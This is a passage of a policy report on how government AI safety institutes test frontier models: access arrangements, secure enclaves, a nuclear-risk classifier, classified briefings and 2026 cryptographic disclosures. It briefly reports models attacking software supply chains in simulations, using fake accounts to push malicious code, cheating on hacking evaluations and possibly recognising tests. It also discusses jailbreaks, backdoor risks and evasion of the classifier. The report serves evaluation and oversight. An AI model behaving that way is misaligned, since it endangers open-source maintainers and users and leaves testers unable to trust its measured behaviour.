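*Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own investigation also judged the behaviour severe. The two sides agreed that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they had tested, but disagreed about why newer models did better, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). Newer models may be better trained, or they may be better at noticing a test, in which case the improvement might disappear in ordinary use. A government that relied only on the developer's analysis might never have heard both explanations.

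The institute applied what it had learned to the next major model. OpenAI introduced GPT-6 Astra in September as the world's most "intelligent and aligned" model, where "aligned" means roughly that it does what its developers and users intend. On September 28, a few weeks after the release, UK AISI reported that in simulations the model carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks more often than OpenAI's previous models had. This specific weakness contradicted the general impression OpenAI had given, although one kind of simulation cannot refute a claim about a model's behaviour as a whole. Customers were already using the model when they heard about the weakness.

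### Late and missing access

Early access was hard to get at first. At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, the British government announced that leading companies had agreed to testing before release. UK AISI wrote in February 2024 that this testing had begun. The *Financial Times* reported that month that companies wanted to know more about the tests, including how long they would take and what feedback would follow. In April, *Politico* found that most leading laboratories had still not provided early access, with Google DeepMind a partial exception. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told *Politico* that pre-deployment testing was a nice idea but very difficult to implement.

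The situation improved within months. UK AISI ran an early test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that June, and by December the British and American institutes had jointly tested two more models before deployment, the upgraded Sonnet and OpenAI's o1. So the early trouble arose at least partly because procedures were still being worked out.

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, and published a safety document only weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, which accused Google of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul the year before. One complaint was that UK AISI had not received the model before the public did. Google replied that UK AISI and other outside testers check its models, including Gemini 2.5, but it did not say when the institute had tested the model.

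Both sides could make their case because "access before release" can mean several things. A laboratory may hand over an early copy, as Anthropic did with a pre-release snapshot of Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025. It may provide the finished model without the finished safeguards, as roughly happened with GPT-5.5. Or it may provide exactly what customers will get, a few days early. Testers can vouch for the product only in the last case. Publishing three dates for every model would settle most arguments of this kind: the day the institute first had access, the day it received the final version and the day of public release. None of these dates would reveal a commercial secret once the model was out.

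The published results from 2026 also have gaps. The Zero Energy results cover only three models, all from OpenAI. UK AISI says it expects to test models from other laboratories, but for now officials cannot use the range to compare OpenAI's models with Anthropic's or Google's. The reason may simply be that the range is new, but outsiders cannot tell whether UK AISI has not had time to test other models or a laboratory has refused.

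### Money and leadership

CAISI has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to an Associated Press report of November 2026, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). That would put the British budget at around $80 million. If a technical employee cost $250,000 a year including overheads, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers, secure buildings or outside experts.

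In hacking tests, at least, building the test costs more than running the models. Building the Zero Energy range took five months, while all twelve of GPT-6.2 Astra's runs on it cost about $2,000 in total at the median price. The institute had hoped the range would stay difficult for some time, but Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the models "blew through" its toughest tests the first time. A testing body therefore has to keep designing harder tests before anyone knows how good the next model will be, and a small one will struggle to do this for hacking, biology and loss of control all at once.

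CAISI has also had trouble keeping a director. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, and dropped him within days. Transformer, citing the *Daily Signal*, wrote that the department changed its mind before Burns had finished the hiring process. His replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science. Fall was director at the time of the new testing agreements in May but resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since also served as acting director.

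Britain reorganised its institute too. In July 2026 the government abolished the science department that housed it and moved the institute into a new office serving the prime minister and the Cabinet. The testing continued, and several of the institute's most important results came out afterwards. The effect of the American turnover is harder to judge, partly because CAISI stopped publishing its assessments in the summer.

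CAISI can still do useful work on its budget, as the ChatGPT agent findings show. It also shares work with UK AISI. In July 2026 the two institutes jointly tested Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that it trailed the leading American closed models at hacking. But a small staff can take on only a few problems, and without a director it is harder for CAISI to choose them well or to press a company for earlier access.

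### New knowledge or a second opinion?

The institutes' tests of individual models have often confirmed what the developer already suspected about their capabilities. Before GPT-6 Astra's release, OpenAI had written that it could not rule out a "Critical" level of hacking ability, the highest in its safety policy. A model reaches that level if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. By the time of release, OpenAI had concluded that GPT-6 Astra had reached that level.

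UK AISI agreed in December, but it contributed more than its agreement. Gooding's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* lists the evidence that accompanied the release, including previously unknown flaws the model had found in browsers and operating systems. That evidence bears mainly on the first route to "Critical". Zero Energy tested the second route, on a network that OpenAI had not designed.

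Independent tests do not always agree. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private testing company Irregular, found that the model solved 39 per cent of the company's hard challenges, up from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but none in the most difficult category. Someone who saw only those figures would have expected GPT-6 Astra to fail at least occasionally on Zero Energy. Officials deciding how urgently to warn the public are better off with both sets of results.

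The institutes have a clearer advantage in comparing developers. A government tester may see several companies' models before the public does, while a laboratory knows very little about its rivals' unreleased models. UK AISI measures the length of a hacking task by the time a human expert would need, and estimates the longest task a model can complete with 80 per cent reliability. In November 2025 it estimated that this length was doubling every eight months. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that by February 2026 the institute had cut the doubling time to 4.7 months, which raises the implied growth from about 2.8 times a year to about 5.9 times. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend.

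The same approach shows how long defenders have before a capability becomes available to everyone. In the summer of 2026 the institute found that leading open-weight models were about as good at hacking as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. A minister could use the latest estimate to set a deadline for securing hospital networks, and no single developer would have been well placed to provide it.

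These measurements also have weaknesses. UK AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all of its hacking evaluations. Cheating can make models look more capable than they are. UK AISI has also found that tight limits on computing make models look less capable. A government comparing two models has to be sure that the testers treated both the same way.

The evidence that institutes find things companies didn't already know is strongest for safeguards. OpenAI and Anthropic changed their products after the 2025 findings, which they would have been very unlikely to do for flaws they had already found and decided to accept. Nobody can say how much the institutes add on average, because companies announce the successes and rarely mention tests from which they learned nothing.

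Better records would help show what an institute's testing adds to what the developer already knows. Before testing starts, the developer could deposit a sealed list of the flaws it has found and the scores it expects, which both sides would later compare with the institute's results. If the institute's scores nearly always matched the predictions, the institute would mainly be providing a second opinion. That would still be useful to officials who do not trust the company, but the match would be a reason to spend the money on other kinds of test.

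The lists of flaws would be even more informative. Suppose the developer has found 20 flaws and the institute finds 12, 9 of them on both lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from this kind of overlap by multiplying the two counts and dividing by the number in common. Here that gives 20 × 12 ÷ 9, or about 27 flaws in total. Together the two teams have found 23 different flaws, so perhaps four remain. If only 2 flaws were on both lists, the estimate would rise to 120, with 90 still undiscovered.

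The method assumes that the teams search independently and that all flaws are equally easy to find. Neither assumption is quite true, and because both teams tend to find the obvious flaws first, the estimate will usually be too low. Even so, if the overlap were small, officials would know that the institute was finding flaws the developer had missed and that the model probably needed more testing before release.

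## Can a model be examined without exposing its secrets?

UK AISI and CAISI had more access than any customer has when they found the safeguard flaws of 2025, and Anthropic was in daily contact with their testers during critical phases. More access usually helps testers find more, but it also gives them, and anyone who breaks into their systems, more to steal. A government therefore has to decide how much access testers need to answer a question, and where the model should run while they work.

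### What each depth of access can prove

With black-box access, a tester sends questions to a model and sees only its answers. The answers can prove that the model can do something, or that a safeguard fails, but they are weak evidence that the model can't do something. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries on average, a tester who asks 1,000 times has about a 10 per cent chance of seeing one. Black-box access exposes fewer secrets than other kinds of access, though the answers have some value to a competitor.

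Grey-box access adds some of the model's internals. A tester may see how likely the model was to choose each word, or may fine-tune it, which means training it a little further on new examples. The probabilities help with rare answers, because the tester can supply a dangerous text and calculate the chance that the model would write it, though only in that exact wording. Fine-tuning helps distinguish refusal from inability. If a little extra training gets a working attack out of a model that previously refused, the model probably had most of the skill already. However, word probabilities help an imitator more than plain answers do, and a fine-tuned copy may have lost its safeguards.

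White-box access covers the weights, the model's internal activity as it runs, and the company's documents on how it built the model. Testers could use it to study whether Mythos 5's successors behave better or just recognise tests more often. A model's internal activity may contain signs that it has recognised a test, though those signs are still hard to read. This access exposes the weights and probably some algorithmic secrets.

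Some security researchers are unsure what type of access the laboratories have given them, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. These researchers can report a successful attack but can't conclude much from a failed one.

### RUSI's matrix of access and risk

The same think tank has published the most detailed public attempt to match access to danger. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, identify seven categories of risk:

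- model theft, either by copying the weights or by training an imitation on the model's answers;
- capability reconstruction, in which someone learns enough about the training process to build a similar model;
- model manipulation, such as planting a hidden backdoor;
- jailbreaks and other ways round the safeguards;
- accidental exposure;
- credential compromise, in which an attacker steals a tester's login;
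- access persistence, when access continues after the test should have ended.

They treat weaponisation, using the model to do real harm, as a possible outcome of the others. They count six types of access in their summary and seven in a later chapter, but the matrix has eight rows because it separates training data from evaluation data. A dash below means they gave no rating.

| Type of access | Theft | Reconstruction | Manipulation | Jailbreak | Accidental exposure | Stolen login | Persistence |
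| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions and answers | Medium | Low | – | High | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Reading the internals | High | Medium | – | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Changing the internals | Medium | – | High | High | Medium | Medium | High |
| Configuration | – | – | Low | Medium | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | Medium | Low | High | Medium | – |
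| Evaluation data and results | – | Medium | Low | Medium | High | Medium | – |
| Tools and connections | – | – | – | Medium | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | Low | Medium | High | High |

"High" means that an attack would be significantly harder without that type of access. "Medium" means that the access helps an attacker but is not the main route, and "low" means that it contributes only indirectly.

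A government institute in particular should worry about the high rating for accidental exposure of evaluation results, because it builds up a file of working jailbreaks and known weaknesses even if it never handles a model's weights. The high rating for jailbreaks through ordinary questions is less worrying than it looks, because every customer can try the same thing once a model is on sale. A government tester therefore adds risk mainly before release or when using a version with reduced safeguards.

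Hurel and colleagues then match the risks with technical, procedural and contractual controls. To guard against theft, they suggest secure enclaves, "no-export environments" that data cannot leave, logs of each session, staff screening and a duty to destroy data afterwards. To guard against reconstruction, the developer would limit testers to the functions they need and review the pattern of their questions. For jailbreaks, they propose agreed rules on disclosure and a time limit on the attack phase. They also recommend that logins expire automatically. They make the developer responsible for all the technical controls, while the two sides share responsibility for nearly all the others.

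Hurel and colleagues consider the power to change a model's internals the riskiest kind of access, but their list of controls has no entry for model manipulation. The nearest item is fine-tuning in a sealed-off environment, which they list under jailbreaks. A simple precaution would be to let testers alter only a separate copy of the model and delete it afterwards, so that no change could reach the version customers use.

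The ratings are informed judgments based on published research, reported incidents, and the views of 39 experts consulted in three online workshops in late 2025 and individually. Google supported the project, and developers have an interest in how dangerous outside access appears, although independent evaluators also took part. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and say that some of the threats are hypothetical.

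A bigger limitation for governments is that the framework covers evaluation companies and independent researchers but not government regulators. An intelligence agency may have better security than a small testing company, but foreign spies also have more reason to attack it. A laboratory may also fear what a regulator will do with a finding as much as it fears a leak. *Gatekeeping the Frontier* cites this fear of regulators as the reason laboratories are reluctant to give the EU AI Office access.

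### Where the model runs

The simplest arrangement is remote access through the developer's own interface. The company creates an account for the testers, connects it to the unreleased model and switches off any filters it has agreed to remove. The testers' software sends questions and receives answers over the internet, while the model runs on the company's servers and its weights stay there. When the test ends, the company closes the account.

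Remote access protects the tester much less. The company receives the questions in plain text, and the tester has only a contract or a promise that nobody will store them. The tester also has to trust that the model answering is the one the company plans to release.

Testing on the developer's premises allows a deeper look, because testers can use the company's computers to study internal activity or confidential documents without anyone sending a file. The company can keep phones and disks out of the room and check the notes that leave, but not what the testers remember. The company being assessed also watches the testers and controls their equipment and schedule, so a month-long hacking test would be awkward to run this way. Trask, Messing and colleagues write in *Double Blind Evals* (2026) that outsiders who get access to frontier weights tend to have close relationships with the developer,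 such as being its employees. Such ties make testers less independent.

Technicians can instead install the model in an isolated government facility, on a network without an internet connection. Staff with security clearances question it there, and officials decide which results to share with the company. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reports that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Energy Department responsible for the nuclear arsenal, began testing Claude 3 Sonnet in a top-secret environment in April 2024. In late 2024, Anthropic also made Claude available on a platform run by the software company Palantir and approved for information up to "secret". Scientific American reports that, by public accounts, Claude was the first large language model to operate inside classified systems.

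An isolated network protects the government's questions well, but the safety of the weights then depends on whoever runs the facility. Company engineers without clearances also cannot look at a failed test and point out mistakes, such as a badly configured model, so an agency could easily underestimate what the model can do.

### A limit on what can leave

Whoever hosts the model can also cap how much data leaves the machine each day. This protects the weights well because they are much larger than the results of most tests.

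A model whose weights are one trillion numbers, or parameters, takes up 1 terabyte (1,000 gigabytes) at one byte each. If the host lets out only 1 gigabyte a day, a thief needs 1,000 days for a full copy, and a 30-day review would leak at most 3 per cent of it. Compressing the weights to half a byte each would cut the time to 500 days, but the model would be old by then. Open-weight models catch up at hacking within months, so the thief would do better to wait and download one of those.

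The limit barely affects an ordinary test. Suppose the testers collect 50,000 answers of 2,000 tokens each, a token being a word or part of a word. At 4 bytes per token, those 100 million tokens take up 0.4 gigabytes, less than half of one day's allowance.

Grey-box tests are harder to fit within the allowance. If the model chooses each token from a vocabulary of 100,000, and the testers want the probability of every candidate at 2 bytes each, each token in the answers produces 200 kilobytes of data. The same test then produces 20 terabytes, which would take about 55 years to export. The testers could analyse the data on the machine and take away only their conclusions, or they could keep only the 20 most likely candidates at each step, which would produce about 12 gigabytes, or 12 days of the allowance.

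The limit doesn't prevent distillation, though, in which developers train one model to imitate another using its answers. In 2025 OpenAI said the Chinese company DeepSeek might have done this with OpenAI's models by sending them large numbers of automated questions. The 0.4 gigabytes of answers, or a hundred million tokens, could be used the same way. That is far too little to reproduce a whole frontier model, but it might be enough to pass on a good deal of skill in a narrow field such as hacking. Government testers also tend to collect answers that customers never see, because they test versions with the safeguards off. Hurel and colleagues propose a strict ban on collecting data for distillation during a test, but a ban wouldn't stop a spy from copying the transcripts.

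A cap on outgoing data protects a model's weights well because they are large, but it is poor protection for nearly all other secrets. Even a very small file can hold a valuable secret. An engineer could describe a new training method in a few kilobytes, and a universal jailbreak may fit on a page.

### Running a test that neither side can read

A secure enclave is meant to protect the company's model and the tester's questions at the same time. It is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the owner of the machine cannot read. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to prove that it is genuine, and it makes a fresh key every time the enclave starts to encrypt everything in the enclave's memory. Trask and colleagues describe a test that runs roughly as follows:

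1. The company and the tester agree on the software, and one of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts it.
2. The chip produces a hash, a short fingerprint of all the software on the machine, and signs it.
3. Each side checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with the one it expects. A single changed line of code would give a different fingerprint.
4. The company sends in its weights and the tester sends in the questions, both over encrypted connections. Each side also submits the code it wants to run.
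5. Each side reviews the other's code and approves it.
6. The enclave runs the test, sends the results to whichever side the two have agreed on and shuts down.

The code reviewed in step 5 may also contain secrets. Trask and colleagues therefore let each side black out parts of its code, provided the hidden parts use only functions from an approved list. None of those functions can send data out of the enclave, so the other side knows that the hidden code can't do so either, even though it doesn't know what that code does.

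If everything works, nobody can cheat unless the cloud company and the chip manufacturer conspire. There is less evidence of how such methods perform in practice. In 2023, OpenMined, a non-profit that develops software for studying private data without seeing it, ran an early trial of such software with the French video platform Dailymotion. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems* (2025) describes the trial as a proof of concept under the Christchurch Call, an initiative against extremist content online.

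The first trial with a government AI institute followed in 2024, when OpenMined worked with staff from UK AISI and Anthropic (Trask, Yesilyurt et al., *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*). The old public model GPT-2 stood in for Anthropic's secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's questions. The process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds with everybody on the same call. Transferring the data and running the test took 1 minute and 11 seconds, and people spent the remaining nearly 27 minutes creating and approving the computation. Real weights and real questions would presumably need lawyers and a much longer review.

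In August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a test in which both sides had real secrets to protect, described in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026). The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with questions that no model had ever processed, from a reserve kept by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran its own private questions about harmful content in a Singaporean context. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that the testers could not see the weights and that Google DeepMind could not see the questions or the answers.

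The separation was less complete than the principle requires. Google owned both the model and the cloud it ran on. Google's services signed and verified the proof that the enclave was running the right software, and some of Google's code stayed hidden because it was too hard to rewrite in a form that outsiders could inspect. Trask and colleagues, many of whom work for Google, disclose all this, and AVERI knew about the hidden code and accepted it. A government that trusted Google less could insist on a cloud that belonged to neither side, as in the 2024 trial, which ran on Microsoft's.

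Model size is the next obstacle. The Gemini test ran on a single Nvidia chip with 80 gigabytes of memory. A trillion-parameter model would need at least 13 such chips just to hold its weights, and the chips would have to exchange encrypted data constantly. According to the account of the 2024 trial, the timing of these exchanges could reveal something about the model's design.

Enclaves can also have ordinary security holes. When the security firm Trail of Bits examined a system that Meta had built to process private WhatsApp messages in enclaves, it found several flaws that broke the promise of privacy, and Meta fixed them. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) warns that any input missing from the fingerprint can become a way in. ("TEE" stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.)

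Even with a perfect enclave, someone must decide how much of the results testers can see. In the AVERI test, the organisation's staff decrypted the model's answers and judged them, so a dishonest tester could have used them for distillation. The enclave could release only a total score, but then testers could not tell whether the model failed because it lacked the skill or because a question was broken. Hacking tests pose another difficulty because an entire range like Zero Energy would have to run inside the enclave.

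On March 27, 2026, the US government's CAISI signed an agreement with OpenMined to study ways of testing AI while keeping models, data or questions confidential. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) lists national security as a possible reason for confidentiality. For now, enclaves look ready for question-and-answer tests of small models, but the largest models probably still need one of the older arrangements.

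### When the government's test is the secret

*Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that existing methods of secure testing protect the evaluator's secrets less well than the company's. A government has two reasons to hide its questions. If they end up in a model's training data, even by accident, the model may score well because it has seen the answers. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of such leaks in about half of 31 models. The questions may also be dangerous to disclose. A good question about bomb design shows what a bomb designer needs to know, and the classified benchmark under the June executive order presumably shows which attacks the NSA fears.

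Remote access is unsuitable for classified test questions. An enclave in a commercial cloud would hide them from the developer, but encryption alone may not satisfy rules that restrict classified material to cleared people in approved buildings. That leaves an isolated facility, where it is hard to give the developer useful feedback. The developer cannot fix the model if it learns only that the model failed, but showing it the failed questions would reveal the classified material.

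Anthropic and the NNSA found a partial way round this. After about a year of testing Claude in a secure environment, the agency drew up a list of nuclear risk indicators, signs that separate a worrying conversation about weapons from a harmless one about energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level Anthropic's team could receive, while the underlying weapons information stayed classified. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that labels conversations as concerning or benign, and announced the classifier in August 2025.

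The two sides also had to check the classifier even though the NNSA could not share classified material and Anthropic did not want to share its users' conversations. So Anthropic used example prompts from the agency to generate artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* puts the number at more than 300. Anthropic ran them through the classifier and sent the agency the results. The NNSA checked the labels, Anthropic made corrections, and they repeated the cycle.

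In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8 per cent of the concerning prompts, raised no false alarms, and labelled 96.2 per cent of all prompts correctly. Since the only errors were concerning prompts it missed, the 5.2 per cent of concerning prompts it missed were the same prompts as the 3.8 per cent of the total it mislabelled, so about 73 per cent of the prompts must have been concerning. The 300 prompts therefore included roughly 220 concerning ones, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 harmless ones.

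Eighty harmless conversations is a small sample for a claim of no false alarms. A classifier that wrongly flagged nearly 4 per cent of harmless conversations would still make no mistakes on 80 of them about one time in 20. In real use, harmless conversations also vastly outnumber dangerous ones. If 100,000 people ask innocent nuclear questions and ten ask dangerous ones, a false-alarm rate of just 1 per cent produces 1,000 false alarms alongside nine or ten correct detections.

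The classifier did raise false alarms when Anthropic tried it on a limited share of real traffic. News from the Middle East had people talking about nuclear weapons, and the classifier flagged some of those conversations. Anthropic identified these false alarms with a second system, which has more context because it reviews several flagged conversations together. The classifier also caught test prompts from Anthropic staff who did not know it was running. This is better evidence that it works than the artificial test, though Anthropic gave no figures for the false alarms or the staff prompts.

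Secrecy gives the artificial test another weakness. Anthropic built both the classifier and the test from material the NNSA could share, so the indicators and the test might both miss a question that is dangerous only because of a fact that is still classified. The NNSA could check for this by running the finished classifier on classified questions in its own facility and reporting a single percentage. Anthropic's account mentions no such check.

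Anthropic offered the approach to other developers through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that already has a programme on nuclear risks, described in its *AI-Nuclear Workstream*. Wider use would help because a bomb-maker whom Claude refuses to help can try another model. It would also give more people access to the indicators, and anyone who learned them could word questions to avoid detection.

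Arrangements like this also depend on the company's relationship with the government as a whole. In early 2026 Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance, and President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that the Energy Department was soon reviewing all its Anthropic contracts. The review put the nuclear partnership in doubt, even though the dispute had nothing to do with the classifier.

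## What can classified briefings convey?

Anthropic could build its nuclear classifier because the NNSA wrote down part of what it knew in a form Anthropic's staff were allowed to read. A classified briefing is a simpler way to share a secret. People cleared to hear it meet in a protected room, and one of them explains it. Nobody has to hand over a model or build a test, so a laboratory can brief officials within days of finding something. But the officials get only a description and must decide how far to believe it.

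### Who may listen, and what they may do afterwards

Either a laboratory or a government agency can ask for a briefing. A laboratory that discovers something alarming will usually call an agency it already works with. An agency that learns of a plot against a laboratory will invite the company's head of security to a briefing.

Employees of an American laboratory can get a clearance only if a government agency or an already cleared company sponsors them. Investigators then look into their finances, foreign contacts and past conduct, which often takes months. With few exceptions, only US citizens qualify. AI laboratories recruit researchers from many countries, so the person who made a discovery may not be eligible to hear what the government thinks of it.

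A company needs a separate clearance for its site before it can store classified material. Officials check who owns and controls the company, clear its most senior managers, and approve the rooms and computers that will hold the material. Foreign investors can complicate the process. Without a cleared site, a company can still send a cleared employee to a government building, but the employee can't bring back anything in writing.

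In urgent cases officials can clear people for a single briefing. In 2013 the FBI gave temporary clearances to scores of bank executives, who then learned over a secure video link who was attacking their banks' websites.

The most sensitive briefings take place in a room built to prevent eavesdropping, known in the United States as a SCIF. Listeners leave their phones and laptops outside. Notes about classified information are also classified, so listeners leave them behind or lock them in an approved safe. Afterwards they may discuss what they heard only with cleared people who need it for their work, which can exclude their own managers. They may act on the information only in ways that do not reveal it. A security chief who learns that a supplier works for foreign spies can drop the supplier but may not be able to tell colleagues why.

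Agencies partly overcome the limits on sharing classified reports by using a "tear line". The writer adds a shorter version below a line in the report, leaving out the sources and methods, and recipients may pass that version on.

A company that tells the NSA about a new piece of mathematics does not automatically lose the right to publish it, because Executive Order 13526 of 2009 lets the US government classify only information that it owns, produces or controls. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the law treats it as secret from the moment anyone creates it. For most discoveries, officials have to persuade the company to keep quiet. The NSA's own analysis of a discovery is classified, though, so the company could not publish that.

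### What agencies tell the laboratories

National Security Presidential Memorandum 11, which President Trump signed on June 5, 2026, directs agencies to help protect the laboratories. According to the Congressional Research Service's summary, the defence and energy secretaries, the Director of National Intelligence and the director of the NSA must work with industry on the security of data centres and advanced AI. This could include information sharing, joint testing and research, and technical support. The NSA is to work through its AI Security Center. The duty falls on the agencies, and companies can presumably decline the help. When the help involves classified information, the number of cleared people at each company will limit how much the company can receive.

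On December 8 the NSA announced that it was working with AI laboratories against foreign spying, and said that foreign intelligence services "are actively targeting" the companies (Lotz, 2026, *NSA says it's collaborating with AI labs against foreign threats*). Such a warning helps a company decide what to protect first, but not how to protect it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, argued before the disputes of 2026 that agencies could also share their long experience of running secure facilities. Some intelligence is too sensitive to pass on because it would reveal how an agency got it, but agencies can teach facility security without exposing a source, and much of what they would teach needs no classified briefing.

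A briefing might also have prevented part of Anthropic's dispute over Mythos partners. If officials had told one cleared manager which firms they distrusted, the company could have left those firms off its partner list without seeing the evidence.

Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026) quotes a *Washington Post* report that the CIA is trying to help leading American AI companies keep their lead by giving them some top-secret intelligence and analysis about China's AI work. This appears to break with a long-standing policy against spy agencies giving private American companies foreign trade secrets to help them compete.

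The rules on handling secrets would do little to contain such information once a company had it. Suppose a CIA analyst tells a research director that a Chinese company has had good results with a training method. The director can't repeat this to uncleared engineers, but can move ten of them onto a similar project without giving a reason. The laboratory then benefits from the most valuable part of the secret, which is that the method works. Officials would also choose which companies got the advantage, and the United States would find it harder to object when Chinese spies do the same for Chinese companies. Warnings about spies don't raise these problems, since they only help a company keep what it already has.

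### The encryption weaknesses of 2026

The most important known briefings so far went from laboratories to the government. Public-key cryptography lets a browser and a bank agree on a secret key over an open network. Its security depends on mathematical problems that are easy to set but very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could break the two most common systems, RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, so NIST has issued "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics. Organisations were already moving to them when President Trump ordered the government to speed up in June 2026.

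In a joint statement with OpenAI on December 5, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies wrote that they had "promptly" told the US government and had since consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". VandeHei dates the private conversations to the summer and says the secret held for months.

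The public heard about it in pieces. On Monday, November 30, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, the mathematics behind the post-quantum standards. Independent cryptographers judged the attack impractical. Two days later, the NSA told the owners of national security systems, which hold the government's most sensitive information, to "immediately accelerate" their move to the new standards. The agency mentioned recent discoveries by AI companies and called the combined danger from these and quantum computers "a significant threat". The warning was unrelated to Monday's paper, though many readers understandably connected the two.

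On the same day, the NSA, CISA and the Office of the National Cyber Director said in a joint statement that the advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat", an assessment they had reached in consultation with the technology companies. Paoletto reports in *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* that Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle backed the faster transition.

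Britain's NCSC had heard from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that "that discovery is new, and that discovery is valid", as Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. He confirmed that the discovery concerned algorithms now in use and was unrelated to Monday's paper. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it, and he referred journalists to the NSA on the question of who had made it.

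| Channel | What it conveyed | What it left out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Private disclosure to US officials | The weaknesses themselves | Not publicly known |
| NSA notice, December 2 | AI companies' discoveries affect some encryption in use, so move faster | The companies, algorithms and methods |
| NCSC comments, December 3 | The discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published paper | The discoverers and algorithms, and whether the threat involves quantum computers |
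| Companies' statement, December 5 | Two companies found mathematical flaws separately, and the new standards are unaffected | The algorithms, methods and exact dates |

Anthropic had been much more open in July. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes two attacks found with Mythos Preview, one on a proposed post-quantum signature scheme called HAWK and one on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use. Anthropic seems to go to the government first when a cryptographic result puts systems in use at risk, and to publish the result otherwise.

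### Can officials warn people without revealing the secret?

The NSA was lucky that a remedy already existed. It could tell organisations to do something they already had good reason to do, without explaining the new reason. Its notice told them to list everywhere they used encryption, write the new standards into purchasing contracts, and give priority to the software built into devices, which may be impossible to update later. *What Does the NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Memo Mean?* (2026), from the think tank R Street Institute, describes "a strange tension" in the information and notes that the steps begin with an inventory.

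Even this advice hinted at the secret. Matishak and Martin (2026) reported in *Feds* that the accompanying guidance told operators to find and remove several encryption methods, including some that websites widely use. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a well-known cryptography library, inferred from the flagged algorithms that the secret might be an attack on common 256-bit elliptic curves that needs no quantum computer. The security writer Bruce Schneier heard from a source he considered reliable that one such curve, P-256, was "broken", though cryptographers use that word more loosely than most people do. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, said that officials had briefed his company and advised people to assume that both RSA and elliptic curves were affected. None of this confirms which algorithm has the flaw, but it greatly narrows where a rival needs to look.

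*Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collected these clues and criticised the secrecy. NIST is responsible for civilian encryption standards, but it posted only one short notice, late on December 3, and didn't link to it from its home page. The notice named no algorithms and seemed to be about Anthropic's published paper rather than the private findings. Soghoian believes that the experts who know more have promised to keep quiet and risk losing access to further information if they talk. He fears that panic will push organisations into a rushed upgrade that costs more and takes important systems offline.

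*The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that mixed messages left even security experts struggling to judge the threat, while Bitcoin and other cryptocurrencies plunged. An American official felt it necessary to tell people not to hoard food. *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) reported experts' view that there was no evidence AI had cracked modern encryption. A single announcement on December 2, naming the companies and separating their findings from Monday's paper, would have prevented some of this confusion. The companies published both facts three days later, so it is hard to see what the delay protected.

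The earlier months of silence are easier to defend. If the conversations began before summer ended on September 22, officials had at least ten weeks' notice, but few organisations could have changed their encryption in ten weeks. Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to take several years, and even after bringing the date forward they expect to finish in the first half of 2027. However, the NSA says adversaries already record encrypted traffic in the hope of reading it later, and no upgrade will protect messages they have already copied.

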